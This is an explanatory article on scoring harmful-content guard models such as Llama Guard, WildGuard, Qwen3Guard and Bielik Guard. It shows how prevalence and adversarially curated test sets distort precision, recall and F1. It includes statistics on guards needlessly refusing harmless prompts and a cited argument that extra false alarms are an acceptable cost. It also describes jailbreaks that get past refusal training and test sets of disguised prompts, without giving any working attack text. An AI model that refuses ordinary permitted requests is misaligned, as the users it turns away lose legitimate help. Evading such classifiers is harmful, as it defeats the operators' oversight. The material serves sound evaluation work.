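# Evaluating harmful-content classifiers on adversarially curated test sets: precision, recall and what the numbers hide

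## What a harmful-content classifier does and how it is scored

A harmful-content classifier is a model that reads the text going into or coming out of a language model and decides whether that text is harmful under a written policy. Companies that run chatbots add one because a chatbot's own training to refuse harmful requests is unreliable. Users get past that training with jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request or include arguments for answering it. Older classifiers are small models with a fixed set of outputs. The newer design, which Meta's Llama Guard established in 2023, is the guard model, a language model that developers train further to classify harmful content.

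Developers compare classifiers by their scores on public test sets, usually precision, recall, or F1, which combines the two. These scores have exact definitions and are easy to compute, but it is harder to tell how well they reflect performance in everyday use, because many of the best-known test sets consist of items written or chosen to be difficult.

### Where the classifier sits

A classifier can check prompts before they reach the main model. In the system that Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) describe in *TWGuard*, one or more classifiers judge each prompt, and an unsafe verdict leads to a block or a warning. A classifier can also check the main model's response before the user sees it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two variants of Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team. One variant judges finished text, and the other scores each token (a word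 or piece of a word) as the main model produces it, so that the system can cut off a harmful answer partway through. Some classifiers also accept a whole conversation as input.

Judging whether a prompt is harmful and judging whether a response is harmful are different tasks. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) say in *Llama Guard* that they were the first to separate them. In their example, a user asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant recommends stealing one from the zoo, which is a crime. In testing, it is more common for the request to be harmful and for the main model to politely refuse it. WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, also judges whether the response is a refusal. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) explain why in *WildGuard* with the prompt "How to kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a running computer program.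 Any likely response is harmless, whether the model explains the command or refuses to discuss violence, so a harm label alone cannot reveal the needless refusal.

A classifier that judges a response normally also reads the prompt for context, and the prompt can bias the verdict. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested several guard models on 250 pairs, each with the same safe response attached to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one. The models were asked to judge only the response, so the verdict should have been the same in both cases. With the unsafe prompt, the share of unsafe verdicts rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard. Google's ShieldGemma, which uses separate instructions for prompts and responses, did not change any of its verdicts.

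Large systems chain several classifiers. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes small, fast, high-recall classifiers that flag any content in the area of concern, and a slower reasoning model that reviews what they flag. In some launches this reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power. A false alarm at the first stage only adds a review, but one at the last stage can deny a user an answer, so an error rate that is tolerable at the first stage may be too high at the last.

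### From text and policy to a verdict

A classifier applies a policy to a text, though the policy may not be part of its input. In what OpenAI describes as the traditional approach, people label thousands of examples under the policy and the classifier learns the boundary from those labels. Llama Guard gets its policy in the prompt, as a numbered list of harm categories that describes what is safe and unsafe in each. Its developers trained it on six categories of their own, including criminal planning and self-harm, but an operator can substitute others. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is designed for operators to write the policy themselves. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and short examples near the boundary, ideally in 400 to 600 tokens. The simplest output is a single character, 1 for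 a violation and 0 for none.

A classifier's taxonomy is its list of harm categories and their definitions. Taxonomies differ between classifiers. Qwen3Guard's includes copyright violation and false information about politics, while ShieldGemma's six harm types include neither. Two classifiers can therefore disagree about a text even when each applies its own taxonomy correctly.

The verdict may be a bare label, or it may be a score between 0 and 1. With a score, the operator sets a threshold, and the classifier flags whatever scores above it. A guard model writes words, however, so the score has to come from somewhere, and it usually comes from the first token of the answer. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a number, the logit, to every token in its vocabulary; a higher logit means a more probable token. Llama Guard's answer begins with "safe" or "unsafe", each of which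 is one token, so only two of the logits matter. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the standard formula. If u is the logit of "unsafe" and s the logit of "safe", then

score = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

Suppose u is 2.0 and s is 0.5. The score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or 0.82. The classifier flags the text if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9. *ShieldGemma* (2024) uses the same method with the tokens "Yes" and "No". The model answers one question for each type of harm, and the highest score is the overall score.

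Such a score is a poor estimate of the probability that a text is harmful. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models and found that most predictions from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence between 90% and 100%, well above what their accuracy justified. WildGuard's confidence matched its accuracy best on prompts, but the average gap was still 14.4 percentage points. The model ranks a text scoring 0.95 as more suspect than one scoring 0.80, but the share of texts scoring 0.95 that are harmful may not be 95%.

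Not every guard fits this scheme. WildGuard outputs three yes-or-no labels, so Mozilla.ai's documentation page *WildGuard* leaves the score field empty. Researchers who run the model themselves can still compute a score from its logits, as Liu and colleagues did. gpt-oss-safeguard writes its reasoning before the verdict, so its first token does not indicate whether the content is harmful. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in its strict mode and as safe in its loose mode. Guards that score a response as it is generated need a rule for combining the scores. One guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) flags a response if any single score reaches 0.91 or if three in a row reach 0.86.

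Some of these guards are old for this field, but developers still compare new ones with them. In November 2026, *PGuard* (2026) used Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Llama Guard 4 as baselines, and *HaloGuard 2.0* included ShieldGemma and gpt-oss-safeguard among its own.

### The four outcomes and the measures built on them

Whatever the rule, the classifier either flags an item or does not. To score it, a tester needs items already labeled harmful or benign, usually by human annotators. Each decision has one of four outcomes. A true positive is a harmful item the classifier flagged, and a false negative is a harmful item it missed. A false positive is a benign item it flagged, and a true negative is a benign item it let through.

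Take a test set of 1,000 items, 500 of them harmful, and a classifier that flags 90% of the harmful items and 5% of the benign ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 450 true positives | 50 false negatives | 500 |
| Benign | 25 false positives | 475 true negatives | 500 |
| Total | 475 | 525 | 1,000 |

All the basic measures come from this table.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
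|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | The share of all items that are harmful | 500 / 1,000 = 50% |
| Recall | Of the harmful items, the share the classifier flagged | 450 / 500 = 90% |
| False positive rate | Of the benign items, the share the classifier flagged | 25 / 500 = 5% |
| Precision | Of the items the classifier flagged, the share that are harmful | 450 / 475 = 94.7% |
| Alert rate | The share of all items that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly | 475 / 1,000 = 47.5% |
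| F1 | The harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.947 × 0.90 / (0.947 + 0.90) = 92.3% |

Precision is easy to confuse with the false positive rate because both concern false alarms. The 25 false positives are 5% of the benign items and 5.3% of the flagged items. These figures are close only because half the test set is harmful. Precision is calculated from both rows of the first table, whereas recall and the false positive rate each use only one, so precision changes with prevalence even if the classifier stays the same.

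F1 combines precision and recall because either is easy to raise alone. A classifier that flags all 1,000 items has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%. Its F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 66.7%, which is closer to the lower number than the ordinary average of 75%. In counts, F1 equals 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives). A classifier with 450 true positives and a total of 75 false positives and false negatives has an F1 of 900 / 975, or 92.3%. The formula leaves out true negatives, so adding a million harmless items that the classifier lets through would not change F1.

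A classifier's F1 can improve even as it flags many more harmless prompts. In *Reflect-Guard*, Lin, You and colleagues (2026) ran Llama Guard 3 on WildGuardTest, WildGuard's test set, which has 754 harmful and 945 benign prompts. Precision was 91.9%, recall 66.3% and F1 77.0%. That works out to about 500 harmful prompts caught, 254 missed and 44 false alarms, a false positive rate of 4.7%. (The paper's error analysis gives 34 false alarms and 291 misses, which do not match its reported precision and recall.) Lin and colleagues then trained the same model to write a short analysis of each prompt before giving a verdict. Recall rose to 86.3% and F1 to 84.2%, but false alarms rose to 142, a false positive rate of 15.0%, about three times the original rate.

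Lin and colleagues defend this trade-off by arguing that a missed harmful prompt can lead to real harm, whereas a false alarm only produces an unnecessary refusal. Whether this holds for a given system depends partly on how many harmless prompts the system receives for every harmful one, which F1 on a test set doesn't measure.

### Four kinds of test set

The formulas work on any collection of labelled items, but the results depend heavily on the collection method. A random sample of traffic is drawn, without regard to content, from what users of a deployed system send and receive. An enriched sample starts from such traffic, but the collector adds or oversamples harmful items until there are enough to measure recall. An adversarially curated test set consists of items that people or programs wrote, altered or selected because classifiers or models tend to get them wrong. A set of hard benign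 items contains only harmless texts that resemble harmful ones in wording or topic, such as "how to kill a mosquito", so it can yield a false positive rate but no recall.

Rao and colleagues' work includes both an enriched sample and an adversarially curated one. For part of their training data, they took 944 harmful and 944 benign prompts from logs of real conversations, which gave an enriched sample with a prevalence of 50%. WildGuardTest is adversarially curated, and its designers chose the mixture of prompts. Language models wrote harmful prompts across 13 risk categories and benign prompts that look unsafe or touch on sensitive subjects. The designers then had some prompts of both kinds disguised with two to seven jailbreak tactics from real conversations. Three annotators labelled each item, and the majority label was used.

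A test set with a realistic share of harmful prompts is not necessarily a random sample of real use. Chu and colleagues assembled 18,134 prompts for Taiwan, 7.18% of them harmful, a share they describe as the natural distribution in conversations between users and AI systems. Of the 1,302 harmful prompts, 633 are harmless prompts that a language model rewrote to be harmful, 621 come from posts on a public bulletin board, and only 48 come from people talking to an assistant. The source of those 48 held 21,012 distinct prompts, and an automatic filter passed 930 of them to human annotators. If the filter missed few harmful prompts, about 0.2% of the prompts in that source were harmful, roughly a thirtieth of the share in the finished set.

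Operators mostly want to know how a classifier will behave on a random sample of their own traffic, but the scores they can look up come largely from adversarially curated sets and sets of hard benign items. WildGuard's published false positive rates vary widely between such sets. Mozilla.ai reports 1.2% on XSTest, whose benign prompts contain alarming words, and 78.9% on OR-Bench, which tests for needless refusals, but does not state how many items it used. On PHTest, the source of the mosquito question, the rate is 23% according to Lek and colleagues' figures. The highest rate is more than sixty times the lowest, and none of the three was measured on ordinary messages, so it is not obvious what they imply about how many ordinary messages WildGuard would block.

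## How the share of harmful items changes precision and F1

The classifier in the example above caught 90% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 5% of the benign ones. Half of the test set was harmful, so 94.7% of the classifier's flags were correct. In ordinary use the harmful share is usually far smaller, and precision falls with it. If only one item in a hundred were harmful, about 15% of the flags would be correct at the same recall and false positive rate.

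### The formula

Let π be the prevalence, R the recall and F the false positive rate, and suppose that N items arrive. Of these, πN are harmful, and the classifier flags a share R of them, which makes πRN true positives. The other (1 − π)N are benign, and it flags a share F of those, which makes (1 − π)FN false positives. Precision is the true positives divided by all the flags, and N cancels out:

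precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The denominator is the alert rate. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives an equivalent formula and goes on to F1, which in the same symbols is

F1 = 2πR / (πR + (1 − π)F + π)

For R = 0.90 and F = 0.05, 100,000 items give these results:

| Prevalence | Harmful items flagged | Benign items flagged | Alert rate | Precision | F1 |
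|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 47.5% | 94.7% | 92.3% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 13.5% | 66.7% | 76.6% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 6.7% | 26.9% | 41.4% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 5.9% | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 5.1% | 1.8% | 3.5% |

Harmful items become ten times rarer between the last two rows, but the alert rate falls by less than one percentage point. Almost every flag is a false alarm by then, so the alert rate is close to F. An operator who only counts flags would hardly notice that harmful items had become rarer.

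The ratio of correct flags to false ones equals π/(1 − π) times R/F. For this classifier R/F is 18. At a prevalence of 1% there are 99 benign items for every harmful one, so there are 18 correct flags for every 99 false ones. Raising R from 90% to 100% would lift precision only from 15.4% to 16.8%, whereas cutting F from 5% to 1% would lift it to 47.6%. For half of the flags to be correct, F would have to be about 0.9%.

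All of this assumes that R and F stay the same when π changes. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) state the assumption formally in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*: the distribution of items within each class is fixed, and only the proportions of the two classes vary. This is a strong assumption for an adversarially curated set, because it requires the harmful messages in real use to be the same sort of messages as the harmful items in the test set, and likewise for the benign ones.

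### The base-rate fallacy

When a condition is rare, most positive results can be wrong even if the test is 99% accurate. People tend to overlook this, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the point to software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in, and credits the idea behind the approach to earlier work by Matthews. It begins with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, when one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 sick test positive, but so do 9,999 of the healthy, so a positive result means about a 1% chance of being ill.

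Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of them hostile. If the detector catches every break-in and raises one false alarm per 100,000 benign events, 66% of its alarms are real. At one false alarm per 1,000 benign events, the security officer gets a hundred false alarms a day and two real ones, so about 2% are real. Lowering recall from 100% to 70% matters much less. At the lower false alarm rate, it reduces the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for such a system, and expected an officer who gets so many to start ignoring the real ones too. The paper acknowledges that the number of break-ins is an assumption, but the conclusion holds for any prevalence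 of that order.

A classifier in front of a chatbot may trigger refusals without human review. Low precision then means that most of the refused requests are harmless. At a prevalence of 1%, this would be true of 4,950 of the 5,850 refusals in the table. Whether this is tolerable depends on the intervention's drawbacks and how much harm it prevents, a point *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes about defences against impersonation. A warning that the user can dismiss disrupts them less than an account suspension.

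*PreAct-Bench* (2026) makes the same calculation for language models. It puts the share of malicious queries in real use at 8%, based on two collections of real conversations. Out of 100 queries, a detector that correctly classifies 90% of malicious queries and 90% of benign ones would correctly flag about 7 and wrongly flag about 9, so 44% of its flags would be correct.

Prevalence varies between services. The Taiwanese data pool of Chu and colleagues is 7.2% harmful, but in its one source of assistant conversations the share is about 0.2%. The classifier in the table would have a precision of 58% at 7.2% prevalence and 3.5% at 0.2%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* therefore recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of prevalences, and separately for parts of the traffic where prevalence differs.

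An operator can also change prevalence by choosing what to check. The same paper suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share. Chaining classifiers has a similar effect. If the classifier in the table screens traffic that is 1% harmful, 15.4% of what it flags for review is harmful. A second classifier with the same R and F would then reach a precision of 77%, though the pair would catch only 81% of the harmful items. This is the favourable case, because it assumes that benign messages wrongly flagged by the first classifier are no more likely than other benign messages to be wrongly flagged by the second.

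### Three thousand Polish prompts

*Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) directly measures the precision of guard models on real traffic. It introduces a family of small classifiers for Polish and compares three of them with four other classifiers on 3,000 user prompts. The prompts were a random, unfiltered sample from Polish conversations with language models, and none was used to train Bielik Guard. Each classifier ran at its default threshold, and a prompt counted as "unsafe" if the classifier flagged it in any harm category.

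Two annotators independently judged every text that at least one classifier had flagged, and a third settled disagreements. The classifiers have different taxonomies, from five categories for Bielik Guard to fifteen for HerBERT-PL-Guard, another Polish classifier. The annotators therefore judged the texts separately under each taxonomy, so that a classifier's flag counted as correct if the text was harmful by that classifier's own definitions. The paper reports percentages, and since there were 3,000 prompts the counts follow from them:

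| Classifier | Flags | Confirmed harmful | Precision | Alert rate | Published "FPR" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B v1.1 | 85 | 66 | 77.65% | 2.83% | 0.63% |
| Bielik Guard 0.5B v1.1 | 89 | 67 | 75.28% | 2.97% | 0.73% |
| Bielik Guard 0.1B v1.0 | 110 | 74 | 67.27% | 3.67% | 1.20% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 31.55% | 6.87% | 4.70% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 13.62% | 10.77% | 9.30% |
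| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 581 | 66 | 11.36% | 19.37% | 17.17% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 537 | 42 | 7.82% | 17.90% | 16.50% |

Bielik Guard 0.1B v1.1 flagged 85 prompts and Qwen3Guard flagged 581. Each had 66 confirmed flags, though not necessarily on the same prompts, since the definitions differed. An operator using Qwen3Guard at its default setting would have interfered with almost one prompt in five, and 515 of those 581 interventions would have been wrong.

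The last column divides wrong flags by all 3,000 prompts, whereas the false positive rate is usually defined as wrong flags divided by benign prompts. Bielik Guard 0.1B v1.1's 0.63%, for example, is 19 / 3,000. The number of benign prompts is unknown because nobody labelled the prompts that every classifier let through. At least 66 prompts were harmful under Qwen3Guard's taxonomy, so at most 2,934 were benign, and Qwen3Guard's true rate was at least 515 / 2,934, or 17.6%. The error is small here because nearly all the prompts were benign. On a test set that is half harmful, dividing by all items would give half the true false positive rate.

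Wróbel and colleagues also could not measure recall, because the missing labels left the total number of harmful prompts unknown. (Some ways of sampling traffic make it possible to estimate recall, but they require more annotation.) The table does give an upper limit on recall for version 1.1 of the small Bielik Guard. Version 1.0 uses the same taxonomy and had 74 confirmed flags, so version 1.1 missed at least eight harmful prompts and its recall was at most 89%. It may have been much lower, since Wróbel and colleagues report a recall of 55.7% for version 1.1 on Gadzi Język, a set of 520 harmful Polish prompts. A classifier can reach high precision by flagging only the obvious cases, and this comparison could not have shown whether that happened.

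The multilingual models' low precision on Polish prompts is partly due to poor calibration for Polish, as Wróbel and colleagues suggest, but much of it comes from the low prevalence of harmful prompts. Lin and colleagues measured a precision of 91.9% for Llama Guard 3 on WildGuardTest, which is English and 44% harmful. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision at a prevalence of 2% would be about 22%. Wróbel and colleagues measured 13.6% for the 8B model. Most of the fall from 92% would therefore have happened in any language, and the rest is consistent with a false positive rate about twice as high on Polish prompts.

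### What happens to F1

F1 also depends on prevalence because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In the table for R = 0.90 and F = 0.05, F1 falls from 92.3% to 26.3% as prevalence drops from 50% to 1%, although the classifier is unchanged. Brabec and colleagues show that F1 can fall by different amounts for different classifiers, so the classifier with the higher F1 at one prevalence can have the lower F1 at another.

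Lin and colleagues' training method raised Llama Guard 3's F1 on WildGuardTest from 77.0% to 84.2% but roughly tripled its false positive rate. If only 2% of prompts were harmful, the same recalls and false positive rates would give an F1 of 34% before the training and 19% after it. In 10,000 prompts, the retrained model would catch about 40 more of the 200 harmful ones and raise about 1,000 more false alarms. It has a higher F1 than the original only if more than about 23% of prompts are harmful. Someone might still prefer the retrained model for a service where a missed prompt does serious harm, but its higher F1 on WildGuardTest doesn't justify that choice.

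*PreAct-Bench* contains a sharper reversal. The benchmark asks whether a model can tell, from the early steps of an AI agent's work, that the work will end in something unethical. Half of its 1,000 sequences of steps do. On this balanced set Google's Gemma3-27B had an average F1 of 0.839 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had 0.815. The paper also gives precision at a prevalence of 8%, which was 34.9% for Gemma3-27B and 100% for GPT-5.4. Together with the published miss rates, that works out to an F1 of about 0.50 for Gemma3-27B and 0.82 for GPT-5.4. (The 8% is a rate of malicious user queries, and the paper uses it only as the nearest available stand-in for the rate of misbehaviour by agents.)

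High prevalence distorts F1 in the other direction, by making useless classifiers look good. A classifier that flags everything has R = 1 and F = 1. Its precision is then equal to the prevalence, and

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

A classifier that flags every item has an F1 of 2% when 1% of the items are harmful, 66.7% when 50% are, and 94.7% when 90% are. On WildGuardTest it would score 61.5%, so Llama Guard 3's 77.0% is only about 15 points better than flagging everything. In PreAct-Bench, one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, had an F1 of exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas, the same score as flagging every sequence.

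A classifier that scores below this baseline isn't necessarily worse than one that flags everything, because F1 on a balanced set favors indiscriminate flagging over caution. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B had an F1 of only 0.455 on the balanced set because it missed 62% of the unethical sequences. Yet at a prevalence of 8%, its precision was 89.6%, while a model that flags everything would have a precision of 8%.

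Gadzi Język is the extreme case because none of its 520 prompts is harmless, and 505 (97%) are crime-related. If a classifier only has to decide whether a prompt is harmful, prevalence is 100%, and flagging everything earns a perfect F1. Usually, though, classifiers tested on this set decide separately whether each of five categories applies: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Micro F1 adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives from all five categories, then applies the usual formula to the totals.

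Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, calculated what a classifier would score if it always answered "crime" and nothing else. Their test split has 333 prompts, of which 322 are crime-related, and 375 correct labels in total, since a prompt can belong to several categories. The constant answer gets 322 true positives. It is wrong on the 11 prompts that have nothing to do with crime, and it misses the 53 labels in other categories. So

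micro F1 = 2 × 322 / (2 × 322 + 11 + 53) = 644 / 708 = 0.910

On the same split, Bielik Guard scored 0.903 and Baszta, Górski and colleagues' own classifier, scored 0.929, both after tuning on the other part of Gadzi Język. Bielik Guard therefore scored slightly below the constant answer and Baszta slightly above it. Baszta's lead is statistically significant (p = 0.011), but it is little evidence of whether either classifier can tell one kind of text from another.

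Macro F1, the plain average of the five categories' F1 scores, does separate Baszta and Bielik Guard from the constant answer, which gets 0.197. Baszta gets 0.712 and Bielik Guard 0.782, so their order is reversed. The difference between them could easily be chance, because the set has only four vulgar prompts and that category counts for a fifth of the average.

### Do recall and the false positive rate escape the problem?

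One solution is to report recall (R) and the false-positive rate (F) and leave precision to the operator, since neither rate is calculated from the prevalence, π. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) say in *Prevalence Determines Precision* that these two rates transfer from one collection to another, while precision does not. An operator can combine R and F with the prevalence of any service to calculate the precision there. Brabec and colleagues recommend this over thinning out a test set until its prevalence looks realistic, which throws away data.

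The reply is correct as a statement about the formula. Huang and colleagues also tested the formula on financial data, where they could check every flag. Their detector looked for sudden price moves that would mark an economic announcement, and they ran it on three lists of candidate dates. Real announcements made up 100% of the first list, 82% of the second and 10.5% of the third, and precision was 100%, 91% and 18.3%, respectively. For the third list, the formula predicted a precision of 17.7%, whereas averaging the first two results would have predicted 95.5%.

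The detector in that study had a very poor false positive rate, about 36%, but its precision on the first list was still 100%, as it is for any value of F when every item is real. The formula worked on the third list only because it used the recall measured there. The same detector, on the same kind of data, caught 90% of the announcements on the first list and only about two-thirds on the others.

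Results for guard models show the premise both holding and failing. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained a guard model called Arbiter on WildGuardMix, the dataset to which WildGuardTest belongs, and ran it on three test sets. The prevalences here follow from the other columns:

| Test set | Recall | False positive rate | Prevalence | Precision | F1 |
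|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 86.3% | 6.2% | 44% | 91.6% | 88.9% |
| ToxicChat | 87.9% | 5.2% | 7% | 56.5% | 68.8% |
| AEGIS2.0 | 92.2% | 38.5% | 54% | 73.7% | 81.9% |

Arbiter's F1 was 20 points lower on ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real conversations with a chatbot, than on WildGuardMix. The whole drop comes from ToxicChat's lower share of harmful items, so it isn't evidence that Arbiter copes badly with unfamiliar data. Recall and the false positive rate were both slightly better on ToxicChat. AEGIS2.0 has a higher share of harmful items than WildGuardMix, so precision should have been about 95%, but it was 73.7% because Arbiter flagged 38.5% of the items labelled benign. F1 was still lower on ToxicChat than on AEGIS2.0, even though AEGIS2.0 was the harder set for Arbiter.

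Even the ranking of classifiers by false positive rate can change between test sets. In Górski and colleagues' comparison on PolyGuard-PL, a translated test set that is 43.7% harmful, Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 0.766 and Bielik Guard 0.475, although Bielik Guard had been far more precise on the 3,000 user prompts. Górski and colleagues attribute the conflict to prevalence, arguing that a classifier that flags a lot does well on an enriched set and badly on real traffic. Judging by their own numbers, this is only part of the explanation. On PolyGuard-PL the false positive rate was 8.5% for Qwen3Guard and 19.7% for Bielik Guard, but on the user prompts it was about 17% and under 1%. Prevalence can't reverse that order, because the false positive rate is calculated only from benign items. Some of the reversal may come from thresholds, because Górski and colleagues tuned Bielik Guard's and Wróbel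 and colleagues used the defaults. The benign items were also of different kinds, which alone can change the false positive rate greatly. At one fixed setting, Baszta flagged 5.5% of ordinary safe texts and 85.5% of the "neutral" posts in BAN-PL, a collection from a Polish social network where posts that moderators leave alone are often full of swearing.

An operator who wants to use the formula therefore needs to measure F on the service's own benign traffic, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends. Brabec and colleagues show that when F is small, the relative error in measuring it carries over into precision, so the measurement also requires many benign items. Suppose a classifier with a recall of 90% wrongly flags one benign item out of 500. The estimate of F is 0.2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04% to 1.1%. At a prevalence of 1%, precision could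 then be anywhere from 45% to 96%.

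## What selecting difficult items does to recall and false positives

Recall and the false positive rate do not change with prevalence, but they depend heavily on which kinds of harmful and benign items were chosen for the test set. Llama Guard 3 flags none of the questions in two sets of mathematics problems but 35% of the harmless responses in HarmBench, a test set based on harmful requests. It catches 99% of the harmful prompts in one published set and 50% in another.

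### Where difficult items come from

Researchers collected hard items before guard models existed. Around 2020, language models were matching or beating human scores on standard tests of language understanding, which left little room to measure progress. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways researchers made harder tests. One is to take an existing set and discard the items that are easy for a chosen model. The other is to have people write new items while a model answers them, with an incentive to write items it gets wrong. ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, was written this way in three rounds.

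Developers of harmful-content test sets also use human writers working without a model, automatic rewriting, and sampling from chat logs.

XSTest is a hand-written set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The safe prompts share wording with unsafe ones or mention sensitive subjects. They come in ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, historical events and private facts about fictional characters. Rao and colleagues later had GPT-4 generate more prompts of these types, such as a request for Captain Ahab's social security number. The label of a hand-written item normally reflects whether the writer meant it to be safe or unsafe. Some hand-written sets have no benign items, such as SimpleSafetyTests, which consists of 100 harmful prompts.

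HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests for testing whether chatbots can resist jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues used 239 of its prompts, all harmful, and 596 chatbot responses. Human annotators had judged 270 of the responses harmful.

WildGuardTest, which mixes plain and disguised prompts, is an example of automatic rewriting. Its designers started with 1,725 items. Annotators agreed moderately on whether a prompt was harmful, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The designers dropped the labels on which no two annotators agreed, then ran GPT-4 on the set and inspected every case where its label differed from the majority label.

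Automatic generation makes much larger sets possible. For *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 1,000 safety rules from over 150 policy documents in eight fields, including finance, law and cybersecurity. Language models with weak safety training wrote items that break a given rule, and a further instruction turned these into safe items on the same topic. Each item's label comes from the instruction that produced it. The set, also known as GuardSet-X, has more than 100,000 items, some with added text meant to mislead a classifier.

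*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the closest of these sets to natural traffic. The team randomly sampled opening messages that people sent to a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna over two weeks in 2023, then removed uninformative messages and the few not in English. To save work, they ran Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer, on 7,599 messages and treated the 4,668 with the lowest scores as non-toxic without reading them. In a trial, this rule missed one of 48 toxic messages. Two annotators read each remaining message and settled disagreements by discussion, and the team used GPT-4 to look for toxic messages they had overlooked. Their evaluation used only the messages that people had read, so it left out many of the easiest benign items.

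| Set | Origin of the items | Size | Harmful share | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | People wrote safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording | 450 prompts | 44% | Writer's intention |
| HarmBench responses | Chatbots answered harmful requests | 596 responses | 45% | Human annotators |
| WildGuardTest | Language models wrote prompts and disguised some of them | 1,699 prompts with a label | 44% | Majority of three annotators |
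| GuardSet-X | Language models broke a written rule, then rewrote the item to comply | Over 100,000 items | About half, by design | Instruction used to generate the item |
| ToxicChat | Users wrote to a chatbot | 10,166 prompts | 7.1% | Two annotators, or an automatic filter |

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, trained one version of a guard model on ToxicChat and another on WildGuard's data. The version trained on ToxicChat had an F1 of 83.7% on ToxicChat and 73.8% on WildGuardTest. The version trained on WildGuard's data had 69.3% on ToxicChat and 88.9% on WildGuardTest. Which test set is harder therefore depends on the classifier's training data.

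### Recall among the items that passed the selection

Suppose a curator starts with a large pool of harmful items, on which a classifier has recall R. The curator keeps a share c of the items that the classifier catches and a share m of those it misses. Recall on the finished set is then

measured recall = cR / (cR + m(1 − R))

If R is 90% and the curator keeps every harmful item the classifier missed but only one in ten of those it caught, measured recall is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.10), or 47%, even though the classifier is unchanged. The test estimates recall among the harmful items the curator kept, which equals recall among all harmful items only if c and m are the same.

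Curators rarely know c and m, because they seldom select items with the tested classifier in mind. But they often know what type each item is. If a share w of the harmful items are disguised and the rest are plain, then

recall = w × (recall on disguised items) + (1 − w) × (recall on plain items)

The two recalls on the right describe the classifier, at least for disguises like those in the set, but the curator chooses the weight w.

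Take classifier A, which catches 95% of plain harmful items and 50% of disguised ones, and classifier B, which catches 80% and 75%.

| Share of harmful items that are disguised (w) | Recall of A | Recall of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| 25% | 83.8% | 78.8% |
| 37.5% | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| 45% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| 100% | 50.0% | 75.0% |

A is better below w = 37.5%, where 0.95 − 0.45w equals 0.80 − 0.05w, and B is better above it. Two curators could therefore test the same classifiers correctly and recommend different ones if their values of w fall on opposite sides of 37.5%.

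The 25% and 45% rows correspond to real sets. *Reflect-Guard*, by Lin and colleagues, reports Llama Guard 3's recall on WildGuardTest as 51.3% for disguised prompts, 78.7% for plain ones and 66.3% overall. These figures fit the formula only if w is about 45%, which corresponds to 341 disguised harmful prompts and 413 plain ones. The paper's retrained model, with recalls of 92.1%, 81.6% and 86.3%, also gives a w of about 45%.

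ToxicChat gives a rough idea of w in real use. Lin, Wang and colleagues labelled 7.10% of its messages as toxic and 1.75% as jailbreaking, which they treat as a type of toxicity, so about a quarter of the toxic messages were jailbreaks. At that share, Llama Guard 3's recalls on the two parts of WildGuardTest would give an overall recall of 72%. The messages came from one public demonstration in 2023, and w may be very different in other services.

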